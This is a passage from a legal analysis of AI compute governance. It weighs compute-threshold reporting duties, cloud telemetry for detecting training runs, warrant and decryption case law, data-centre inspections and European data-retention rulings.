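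Even so, few models cross these thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25, and only a handful were above 10^26. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Steady growth between those dates would give roughly 50 to 80 models above 10^25 today, and perhaps 10 to 20 above 10^26. These are estimates because most leading developers no longer publish their models' training compute, which is an argument for requiring reports.

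Defenders of thresholds reply that the number was never meant to measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that it should not by itself decide what a developer must do. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports, which survived in *Shultz*, works this way. Most people who deposit that much are honest, and a report has little consequence for them.

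This answers the complaint about harmless models fairly well if crossing the threshold only requires a short report. It is less persuasive for the EU, where crossing the threshold also brings duties to test the model and reduce its risks. It does not answer the complaint about dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody will look more closely at a model that no one has reported.

How much it matters that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models depends on the test. Under *Zauderer*, a loose connection between the threshold and the danger is enough. Under strict scrutiny, judges may doubt the stated purpose of a law that leaves out much of the problem. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had left equally violent cartoons and books alone and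 could not explain the difference. A legislature could explain that it used compute because nothing else can be counted before a model exists. That explanation would be more convincing if the law also provided another way to reach small but dangerous models and a regular review of the threshold. The EU's law provides both, through the Commission's powers to designate individual models and to change the threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

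### The EU's two weeks

A European company that objected to notifying the Commission would have a weak free speech claim. The European Court of Human Rights has left open whether there is a right not to speak. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012) it rejected the complaint of a psychiatrist who had been convicted after refusing to let other researchers see his study data, which belonged to his university. The company would therefore rely on its business and property rights under the EU Charter.

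The business claim looks weak, because the notification is a short document and the training run costs far more than the paperwork. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million. A judge would scrutinise the penalty more closely, because the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine on that scale would be disproportionate for a notification a few days late, even though the duty to notify is proportionate.

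The presumption of systemic risk raises a more serious objection. In *Oakes*, Canada's Supreme Court struck down a presumption of trafficking because it was not sensible to infer trafficking from a few grams of hashish. Under the AI Act, a model is likewise presumed to pose systemic risk because of the amount of compute used to train it. The developer can rebut this only "exceptionally", by showing that the model has specific characteristics that make it safe despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must normally wait six months before asking again, and it needs new reasons.

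EU judges have accepted presumptions that are very hard to rebut. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that a parent company controls a subsidiary it owns entirely, and so to fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. The Court has held that the difficulty of rebutting this presumption does not by itself make it unlawful. The comparison helps the Commission only while it remains reasonable to infer a model's relative abilities from its training compute. Full ownership will always be evidence of control, but training with 10^25 FLOP is weaker evidence of a model's relative abilities each year. A developer in 2028 would have a better case than one today, unless the Commission had raised the threshold by then or had shown itself willing to accept good rebuttals.

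Trade secrecy should not defeat the duty either, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential information. A developer that wanted to withhold the figure itself would have to explain how disclosure would cause harm. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice let the agency release a drug company's clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how each passage would help its competitors. The public list of models could do more damage than the notification. If the Commission listed a model before its release, rivals would learn that it was coming. The list's purpose does not seem to require that, so the Commission could wait until the developer announces the model.

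### Would something milder do?

Confidential filing is the most obvious alternative to publication. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve against claims for compensation. In Europe, a government that published training figures would have to explain why confidential filing was not enough. In *Schecke*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down part of the rules on publishing the names of farm-subsidy recipients because the drafters had not properly considered less intrusive options.

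In the United States, confidentiality gives a reporting law only limited protection against a free-speech challenge. It didn't save the children's law in *NetChoice*. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists. The state had promised to keep the lists private but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings on its website. In April 2026 the justices ruled unanimously for a pregnancy centre that wanted to contest New Jersey's demand for its donor records in federal court. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* notes the justices' view that such a demand can deter people even if only officials see the names. Those cases protect the freedom to join and support a cause, which a count of chip-hours does not affect. They would matter if a report had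 to name the funders or members of a small non-profit laboratory.

Confidentiality weakens one justification for the report, because a state cannot claim to inform customers with a document they will never see. A legislature has to decide whether it wants a security report, which should be confidential and contain little more than numbers, or a consumer disclosure, which should be public and help people choose a product.

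Notice after training is milder than notice before it, because the developer reveals nothing about its plans. How much warning the state loses depends on the speed of the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 100 days on 2,900 H100s, so a developer that notified the Commission two weeks after starting would give it almost three months to prepare. The same run takes ten days on 29,000 H100s and would end before the two weeks were up. The EU's deadline gives useful warning in such a case only because the clock can start when the developer books the chips.

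A government defending early notice would have to show how it uses the extra time. If officials would only file the document, notice at release would work as well, and a German court could find the early version unnecessary. If they use the weeks to arrange testing or to check that the developer can protect the weights from theft, later notice is clearly less effective, since a thief can copy a model on the day training ends. A challenger in Canada could cite California and New York, which do not require advance notice of a run, as evidence that a milder rule works, though neither state has the security duties of a national government.

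Voluntary commitments are the mildest option, and developers have already made several. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In 2025 the EU offered model providers a voluntary code of practice that they could use to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. That record would help a European government at the necessity stage, because it shows that companies can decline voluntary commitments. An American court applying strict scrutiny might be more demanding, since the judges in *NetChoice* treated encouragement of voluntary measures as a real alternative. The state could still reply that those judges had content filters for families in mind, and that parents have no similar way to protect against an unreported training run.

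### When a report becomes a request for permission

Requiring advance notice raises different legal questions if the developer must also wait for permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat two stricter policies for restraining dangerous AI. Under approval regulation, a developer would need a licence to train or release a model. Under research classification, officials could keep AI discoveries secret, as the Atomic Energy Act allows for nuclear weapons.

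Each of these could be a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine and express nothing to a human reader. They conclude that a licensing scheme could therefore survive, and that with enough procedural safeguards it could survive even if a court treated models as speech. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film-censorship case, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove its case there.

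Classification would be much harder to defend. It would restrain scientists from publishing their ideas, and Mark and Scher expect a court to allow that only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government has come close to meeting that standard once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

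A duty to report compute leaves the developer free to train the model and publish whatever it likes about it, so these objections do not apply. They would begin to apply if a statute imposed a waiting period, or let officials treat a notification as incomplete until the developer answered further questions. The EU's notification rule does neither, because the developer may continue training while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. A legislature that wants the reporting duty to survive on its own merits should state in the statute that notification does not delay training, and put any power to halt a run in a separate provision with its own hearing and standard of proof.

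## Could officials look inside the computation or the data centre?

If a developer lied in its report to hide a training run, officials could look for evidence by reading the code and data on the cloud provider's machines or by sending inspectors to the building. Either would intrude much further than requiring a report. American courts generally require a warrant before officials read someone's stored files or enter a business that refuses them, and European courts would demand strong safeguards. How often a government would need to use either method depends on how much it can learn from usage data.

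### What can the provider see?

The provider owns the machines but cannot necessarily read what its customers put on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their files and keep the keys, as Lu describes, so the provider stores data it cannot decrypt. Encrypting stored files doesn't protect a training run, because a processor ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing with it. Confidential computing protects data at this stage by using hardware that runs the customer's program in an isolated part of the machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.

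To prove that the machine is set up this way, the hardware gives the customer an attestation, a signed record of the software it loaded at start-up. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys. Nvidia's GPUs release their encryption keys only after this check succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Prompts, outputs and model weights then stay hidden from the provider in memory and on the links between chips.

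Providers can still see a good deal. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed providers to find out what they collect:

| Data | Does the provider have it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and billing records | Yes | Who rented which chips, and for how long |
| A cluster's power use and network traffic | Yes | Whether many chips are working on one job |
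| Readings from individual chips | Sometimes | How hard each chip is working, and at what kind of task |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the model is and what it learned from |

A cloud provider can use billing records to estimate the most computation a customer could have performed. Suppose an invoice shows 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. At the chip's peak speed of almost 10^15 FLOP a second, the total would be at most about 10^26 FLOP. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, it would be about 4 × 10^25. The provider therefore knows, without seeing any code, that the customer could have trained a model above the EU's threshold but hardly one above California's.

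The invoice does not show whether the customer trained one model, trained fifty, or ran a chatbot. Readings of power, temperature and memory use can help officials find out. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings every second from Nvidia chips. Their software correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2 per cent of the time, without access to code, data or weights.

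The software also flagged about 3 per cent of the jobs that were not training. At those rates, if a provider ran 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 were training, the software would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 300 of the others, so about three flags in four would be wrong. A flag would therefore justify a question to the customer, but not a penalty.

A customer's best precedents for calling such readings a search are cases about homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from the street to detect lamps for growing marijuana. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that a city searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, though it found the search reasonable. Neither ruling helps a company in a data centre much. A data centre is not a home, and the third-party doctrine probably applies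 because the provider takes the readings to keep its own machines running.

Usage data cannot show what data a model was trained on, whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the developer ran the safety test it reported. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. A rule that depends only on the size of a training run can therefore be enforced without inspecting either.

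### A warrant for stored content

The leading American ruling on stored content is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Prosecutors accused Steven Warshak of defrauding customers of his herbal supplement company. They had obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant, as the Stored Communications Act appeared to allow.

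The judges held that people reasonably expect privacy in emails that a provider stores for them, as they do in letters and telephone calls. The Act was unconstitutional so far as it let officials demand those emails without a warrant. The court still let the prosecution use the emails as evidence against Warshak, because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four nearby states, later extended this protection to cloud storage. In *United States v. Lowers*, a detective had opened files from a Google Drive account without a warrant. The government argued that users could not expect privacy because Google's privacy policy warned that it might analyse their files for illegal content. The court disagreed, comparing the user to a hotel guest who expects a housekeeper to come in and clean but does not expect the police to follow.

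*Chatrie* supports the same conclusion. The warrant requirement also protects companies' papers, so it very probably covers a developer's code and weights on a rented server. Officials could still get a warrant against one developer if they had evidence that it had broken the law, but they could not lawfully read every large customer's files in case one of them had done so.

### When does a provider search on the government's behalf?

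A government that may not read customers' files might try to make the cloud provider read them instead. The Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act as the government's agents. Courts have decided when a company counts as an agent mainly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but expressly does not require them to look. Many companies look anyway, using software that reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known images.

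Defendants have argued that the reporting duty turns these companies into government agents, and they have nearly always lost. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which shares only its name with the bank case, the Sixth Circuit ruled that Google was not an agent because no law compelled it to scan. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for Yahoo and Facebook in 2022. In *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025), the Tenth Circuit asked whether officials had known of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or to serve its own ends. The court found the search private because the chat service had scanned images to protect its reputation, users and advertisers.

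The organisation that receives the reports has fared worse in court. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeal judge, treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as an arm of the government. AOL's filter had matched one image attached to an email, and the centre opened the email and all four attachments. This was a new search because it went beyond what AOL had done. An industry clearing house that examined suspicious training runs for the government could face the same ruling.

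All of these companies were free not to search. A rule ordering cloud providers to examine code or training data would take that freedom away. The Supreme Court considered a comparable order in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), where federal rules required private railways to test their crews' blood and urine after serious accidents. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the railways were acting under government compulsion. Lu makes the same distinction for compute. The reporting duty in the 2024 cloud proposal would have covered only training runs that providers knew about, so it would not have made them government agents. A duty to inspect content that their systems now prevent them from seeing probably would make them agents.

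A compelled search can still be lawful if it is reasonable, and the Court upheld the railway tests because of the danger from impaired crews. A government could likewise argue that the danger from AI justifies a search. But the railway crews worked in a heavily regulated industry, and an accident triggered the tests. A duty to examine one model after a serious incident would fit that precedent far better than a duty to scan every customer's files.

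Officials who receive an automated flag may also need a warrant to see what set it off. The Sixth Circuit, and the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (2026), let police open a file without a warrant if its hash matches a known image, because someone at the company once viewed the same image and the police learn nothing new. The Ninth Circuit in 2021, the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* and the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers* required a warrant when nobody at the company had opened the file itself. Even the lenient view probably wouldn't cover software that detects training, because the software only estimates what a job is, whereas a matching hash shows that two files are the same.

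The government's remaining argument is consent, since customers accept contracts that let a provider review their files. *Maher* and *Lowers* both rejected this argument, but other courts have accepted it. *Blocker v. United States, Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in October, asks the Supreme Court to settle the question. Even if the government wins, a monitoring clause that a statute required in every cloud contract would look much less like consent than one a company chose to include.

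### Could the government order providers to write a decryption tool?

If a customer holds the only key, an order to the provider to read the data achieves nothing unless the provider also changes its systems. The government came close to testing an order to make such changes in 2016. A federal magistrate judge told Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a shooting that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without the features that slow down repeated passcode guesses and can erase the phone after ten wrong ones.

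Apple replied that the 1789 statute behind the order did not authorise it, and that making its engineers write the code would compel speech. The FBI then found an outside firm that could open the phone and dropped the case. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that this left unsettled whether the government can demand such help. In a separate case in Brooklyn that year, a magistrate judge refused a similar order because he thought the 1789 statute did not authorise it.

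Lu argues that the First Amendment would forbid a general order of this kind against cloud providers. She starts from the premise that code can be speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 1999 ruling on encryption exports that was later withdrawn, a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, and the judges accepted that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where a law professor wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course on computers and the law.

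Cloud companies also promise their customers that nobody else can read their data, and Lu sees the encryption software as part of that message. She argues that an order to build a way round it would make a company express the government's view of privacy instead of its own. She would therefore apply strict scrutiny, and expects the order to fail because it would expose all customers to find a few, who could evade it by encrypting their data themselves.

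Critics reply that most code is not speech, because its purpose is to make a machine do something. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for other people to read, whereas nobody outside the company would read a decryption tool. The *Junger* court applied only intermediate scrutiny and told the lower court to consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a DVD decryption program. It accepted that the program was partly speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did.

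The critics have the stronger argument, at least for code that a provider writes and keeps to itself. Since 1994, Congress has required telephone companies to design their networks to allow wiretapping, and no court appears to have struck that duty down as compelled speech. The same statute does not require them to decrypt messages when the customer holds the key, so Congress has not gone as far as the order Lu fears. Lu's argument is stronger if the tool would force the company to deceive its customers, for instance with a false attestation that their data was still sealed.

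Providers can object more simply that the government rarely needs their help. A court can order the developer itself to hand over readable copies of its records, and companies, unlike individuals, have no right to refuse on the ground that the records would incriminate them. The order would reach only the developer under suspicion and leave every other customer's encryption intact.

### Encryption and the essence of a right in Europe

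The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on a decryption order. Russian law made messaging services keep the content of all messages for up to six months and give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt them. In 2017 the Federal Security Service demanded that Telegram help decrypt the messages of several users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do so for end-to-end encrypted chats without creating a weakness that would affect all users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that the demand threatened his privacy too.

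In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the judges unanimously agreed with the applicant. They accepted that criminals use encryption, but found that weakening it for all users was disproportionate to the aim, and noted that investigators could get evidence in other ways. They also held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of communications, without adequate safeguards, impairs the very essence of the right to private life.

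Under the EU Charter, a law that does not respect the essence of a right is invalid however much good it does, so this question comes before any weighing of benefits. In 2014 the Court of Justice found that storing everyone's telephone and internet records did not breach a right's essence, because the records left out the content of communications. A year later, in the first case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought over data transfers to the United States, it held that giving the authorities general access to that content did breach it.

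A government could distinguish large training runs from private messages. Code and weights reveal little about anyone's private life, and a power limited to clusters training above 10^25 FLOP would not give general access to communications. But training data can include people's messages and medical records. Providers also tend to offer the same encryption to hospitals and banks as to AI developers, so weakening it for one group could expose the others. A compute rule that required weaker encryption would face the same objection as Russia's demand to Telegram, and a European court would probably strike it down.

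### Inspectors at the door

Inspectors can walk through a data centre without breaking any encryption, but they need a legal right to enter. The leading American case began in 1975, when a workplace-safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Ferrol Barlow, refused to let him past the customer area after learning that he had no warrant, although the statute allowed inspections without one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three.

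The warrant the Court required is easy to get. Inspectors can show a judge that they chose the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in a trade or how long ago the firm was last inspected. They do not need evidence that it has broken a rule. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, which keeps the visit a surprise. The Court expected most owners to let inspectors in without a warrant.

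Data centres are unlikely to fall within the exception for closely regulated industries that *Burger* applied to junkyards, so inspectors under a domestic scheme would need a judge's permission to enter one if the owner refused. For hotel registers, *Patel* required only that the owner have a chance to object before handing over the document.

A provider can let officials into its own data halls and show them its own records, but it can't consent to a search of everything its customers keep there. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. A customer that keeps its own servers in a locked, rented cage has a good claim to the same protection.

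### The chemical weapons model

American law already has a warrant procedure for a comparable problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, many of which are private. A treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, so when Congress passed the statute implementing the convention in 1998, it included the warrant requirement from *Barlow's* in the inspection rules. Officials must first ask the owner for consent, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the next step depends on the type of inspection.

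- **Routine inspections** check that a declared plant is doing what its owner reported. Officials need an administrative warrant, and must tell the judge how the inspectors selected the plant and what they want to see.
- **Challenge inspections** follow another country's accusation that a site is breaking the treaty. Officials need a criminal search warrant, with probable cause and a particular description of the place and the things they are looking for.

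The statute also bars inspectors from some subjects, including financial, pricing, personnel and research data, unless the convention requires access. In a challenge inspection, the convention allows "managed access", which means the site may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random.

This model would suit data centres well. Inspectors can check an owner's declaration that a building holds 30,000 chips by counting the chips in a random sample of racks, with every screen switched off. The stricter warrant is a bigger obstacle. A foreign government's suspicion may rest on intelligence that it will not show to an American judge, so the United States might be unable to honour an AI treaty that promised inspection on demand. No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty,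 so that treaty offers no experience of this problem.

### What European inspectors may do

European law protects business premises too, though less firmly than homes. French competition officials raided 56 road-building companies in 1985 without a judge's permission and seized several thousand documents. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that a company's offices can count as its "home". It found that France had violated the companies' rights because officials alone had decided on the number, length and scale of the raids.

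In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the European Commission may inspect a company without a warrant, provided that judges can fully review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because the Commission had briefed its staff beforehand about a separate suspicion that the first decision did not mention. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips could not use the visit to look for something else.

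The case closest to a shared data centre is *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013). Norwegian tax officials wanted a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared, and the companies objected that most of it had nothing to do with tax. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the demand by five votes to two. The officials had given notice and kept the copy sealed while the companies' complaint was pending. The companies could attend when officials opened it, and the tax office had to destroy the copy after the review. Without those precautions, copying the entire server would have been hard to justify.

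The EU's AI Act relies on demands for information and access instead of site visits. The Commission may evaluate a model if the documentation its provider must supply on request is not enough to judge compliance, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. To do so, it may demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A provider that refuses risks the same fine as one that fails to report a large training run.

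These powers give officials access to content, but only for one model at a time and for a stated reason, so they are far easier to defend than scanning. A demand for source code would face the closest review. If testing the model through an interface would answer the Commission's question, the developer could argue that the Commission did not need the code. EU competition case law, which would probably apply here too, requires companies to answer factual questions but not to admit that they broke the rules.

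### A lawful inspection power

A statute that followed these rulings would let officials make routine visits to data centres above a set size. A published lottery would choose the sites, and officials would get an administrative warrant if the owner refused entry. They would compare the chips' serial numbers, the cabling between racks and the power meters with the owner's declarations and usage records. They would have no authority to log in to customers' machines or copy their files, and they would not inspect the racks of customers below the threshold.

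If the building did not match the declarations, officials could take that evidence to a judge and ask for a warrant naming the developer, the training run and the records they needed. The developer would have to produce readable copies but could ask the judge to keep trade secrets under seal. The provider would have to preserve the data in the meantime but would not have to decrypt anything.

Drafters need to be just as careful about what the chips report automatically. Bernabei and colleagues would limit on-chip monitoring to critical information, but one of their examples is a snapshot of the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a collection of snapshots would be a valuable target for thieves, and a court would treat the snapshots as content. A running total of operations would be enough for most reporting rules without that danger.

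Confidential computing could eventually narrow the inspectors' work further. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could run an agreed program inside the protected part of the machine and send the regulator a signed result, such as a safety test score, without revealing the model or the data. The regulator would have to trust the chip maker's keys and check that the program measured the right thing. When they wrote, nobody had fully proved the method in commercial use, so a government could still argue that only direct examination would work. Once the method is reliable, a European or Canadian court would expect officials who wanted to read the code to explain why a signed result was not enough.

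## What safeguards do courts demand of a monitoring scheme?

A rule that keeps officials away from code and weights still leaves someone holding records of customers, chip addresses and hours of use. Judges who accept that a state may collect such data then ask who may see it, for what purpose, and when it must be destroyed. European courts have worked out their answers since 2010, mostly in cases about telephone and internet records. In several of those cases, the judges accepted the state's aim but ruled against it because its law left these questions open.

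### Telephone records

From 2008, a German law required telecoms companies to keep virtually all their customers' traffic data for six months. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from which mobile cell, but not what anyone said. About 35,000 people filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck the law down in *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form* (2010).

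The judges accepted the storage itself but objected to the rules around it. Six months was about the longest period they would allow, and it helped that the records stayed with many private companies rather than in a single state database. The law had to set a high standard of security, and the judges named measures that experts had proposed to them: separate storage, strong encryption, two people present at every access, and a log that nobody can alter. The police could be allowed to use the data only on specific suspicion of a serious crime, or to avert a concrete danger to someone's life or to the state. A judge had to approve each request, and the people concerned had to be told, afterwards if necessary. The law's rules on security, permitted uses and transparency fell short, so the companies had to delete what they had stored.

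One part of the ruling favours compute rules. The judges rejected the argument that the storage duty burdened telecoms companies too heavily, even though the companies had to pay for the storage themselves. A German court would treat a cloud company's complaint about the cost of keeping customer files in much the same way.

The German law implemented an EU directive, which the Court of Justice struck down four years later in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The directive required member states to make phone and internet companies store traffic and location data on all their users for between six months and two years. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 Austrians brought the cases. The Court accepted that the data could help fight serious crime, but found that the directive interfered with the rights of practically the whole European population, because the records taken together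 show where people live, where they go each day and whom they know.

The directive failed on several points. It covered people without even a remote link to crime and made no exception for lawyers or doctors. It left each state to define "serious crime" and did not require a court to approve access. It gave no reason for keeping data for six months or for twenty-four. The European Court of Human Rights recalled in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* that it also lacked safeguards against abuse and unlawful access. Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data, and they did not have to keep it inside the EU.

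Some governments took the ruling to mean that general retention was lawful with better safeguards, and kept it in their national laws. Swedish law required phone companies to store everyone's traffic and location data for six months. The day after the judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop storing the data, and the regulator ordered it to continue. A British law, which the politician Tom Watson challenged, let ministers order storage for up to twelve months. The Court of Justice decided both cases in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) and held that states could not require general storage of this kind to fight crime, whatever the safeguards. They could require storage in advance only if it was targeted. The law had to limit the kinds of data, the means of communication, the people covered and the storage period, and objective evidence had to link the people or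 places covered to serious crime.

*Tele2 Sverige* turned the criticisms of 2014 into requirements for access. A court or an independent administrative body must approve each request beforehand, except in urgent cases. The authorities must notify the people affected as soon as doing so no longer endangers the investigation. The companies must keep the data in the EU and destroy it irreversibly when the retention period ends.

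### When a state may store data on everyone

The Court relaxed the prohibition in October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep all users' traffic and location data for a year. Governments had argued that targeted storage was useless against threats nobody had yet identified. The Court ruled that the more serious a state's aim, the more data it may have stored about everyone. Fighting any crime justifies storing users' civil identity, and fighting serious crime also justifies storing their internet addresses for a limited period. If a state faces a genuine, present or foreseeable threat to national security, it may order companies to keep traffic and location data as well. The order must expire, but the state can renew it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and issue a binding decision.

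The French law also covered hosting companies, which store other people's content and are the closest equivalent in these cases to a cloud provider. The Court held that the EU's general data-protection law bars states from making these companies keep personal data on all their users without distinction. That holding would be the first obstacle for an EU country that copied the 2024 American cloud proposal, with its access log for every foreign customer.

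The national security exception would be of limited use for compute. If thieves had stolen the weights of a dangerous model and intelligence agencies expected them to rent chips to run it, a government could probably order cloud companies to log all their customers' connections for some months. It could not keep a permanent log on the ground that AI may become dangerous, because that risk is neither present nor specific enough. It also could not easily use chip smuggling as a justification, because in a 2022 Irish murder case the Court refused to treat even very serious crime as a threat to national security. Smuggling for profit probably would not qualify, though smuggling chips to a hostile army might.

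Germany's second law, from 2015, set shorter storage periods of ten weeks for connection data and four weeks for location data, and left out emails and the websites people visited. It also set strict conditions for security and access. According to *CJEU*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim, the law had been on hold since 2017 by the time the Court of Justice ruled against it in *SpaceNet* (2022). The judges said that even ten weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about a person's life. The exemption for about 1,300 organisations, such as telephone helplines, made no difference in a country of more than 80 million people. The conditions on access didn't change the outcome either because, as the law firm Wiggin explains, storing data and accessing it are two separate interferences, so strict rules on access cannot justify the storage.

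In Europe, a government defending a broad compute rule must first show that it needs to collect each data field from each person covered, even if the rule has a confidentiality clause.

### Why the Court accepted address storage in 2024

An internet address identifies a connection, and only the internet provider can match it to a person. In France, agents working for copyright holders join file-sharing networks, record the addresses of people offering pirated works and send them to a public authority, long known as Hadopi. The authority asks the providers who was using each address and sends that person a warning. A second warning may follow, and after a third offence the authority can refer the case to a prosecutor. Piracy at this level is not a serious crime, so under the 2020 scale the providers should not have been storing the addresses for this purpose.

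The full Court nevertheless allowed the scheme in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). It reasoned that storing addresses is a serious interference because someone could combine them with other stored data to reconstruct what a person reads and does online. If the addresses are stored in a way that makes this impossible, the interference is no longer serious, and fighting ordinary crime is enough to justify it. The judges were also concerned that people who commit offences entirely online may leave no other trace, so nobody could identify them without the address.

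Under the Court's conditions, companies must maintain a "genuinely watertight" separation between identity data, addresses, and traffic and location data for the whole storage period. A public authority other than the one seeking access must check regularly that the separation works. Officials may use an address only to identify who was using it. They may not use it to trace the person's browsing, and they may tell others which files the person shared only to refer the case to a prosecutor. A court or independent body must give approval before the authority links a repeat offender's name to the works he shared, since the titles might reveal his politics or sexuality. An independent body must also audit the authority's computer system at intervals.

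La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), a statement by the group that lost the case, calls the ruling a major U-turn that allows access for petty purposes without prior review. That is largely accurate for the first two warnings. But the Court changed its view of how serious the storage is without changing the scale it uses to judge seriousness, so a government that cannot build the separation is still bound by the stricter rules of 2020.

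A third Belgian retention law, passed in 2022 after courts had annulled two earlier ones, is now before the Court of Justice. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed that watertight separation should also be able to justify storing everyone's traffic and location data, according to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He still thought the Belgian law should fail, because it required no such separation and let the companies decide which data they needed and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges.

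Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, regret that the case will not test Belgium's version of targeted storage, which selects areas by criteria that in practice cover almost the whole country. The same objection applies to compute thresholds, since a threshold that nearly every customer crosses would do little to limit who is monitored.

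Germany has begun to use the latitude that the 2024 ruling gave it. A government bill would make internet providers record which customer used which IP address and keep the records for three months, as Nicolas (2026) reported when the bill reached parliament in June. Experts disagreed sharply about it at a hearing in October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still pending in mid-November, when the Piratenpartei, a small digital rights party, called on members to reject it. The party prefers a "quick freeze", in which companies preserve particular data once an investigation has started. A challenger would propose the same milder alternative to a log of cloud customers' connections.

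### Passenger lists and automated flags

A 2016 directive requires airlines to give EU governments passengers' booking records for all flights into and out of the EU, and lets states extend this to flights within the EU. The records contain each passenger's name, contact details, route, means of payment, seat and luggage. Police units compare them with databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. The directive let the units keep the data for five years, with the names masked after six months.

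The Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian human rights league, but only by reading it narrowly. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), says that states may not process passenger records for all flights within the EU unless there is a genuine terrorist threat. Police must delete the records after six months unless objective evidence connects the passenger with terrorism or serious crime. They may use the data only against terrorism and against serious crimes with an objective link to air travel.

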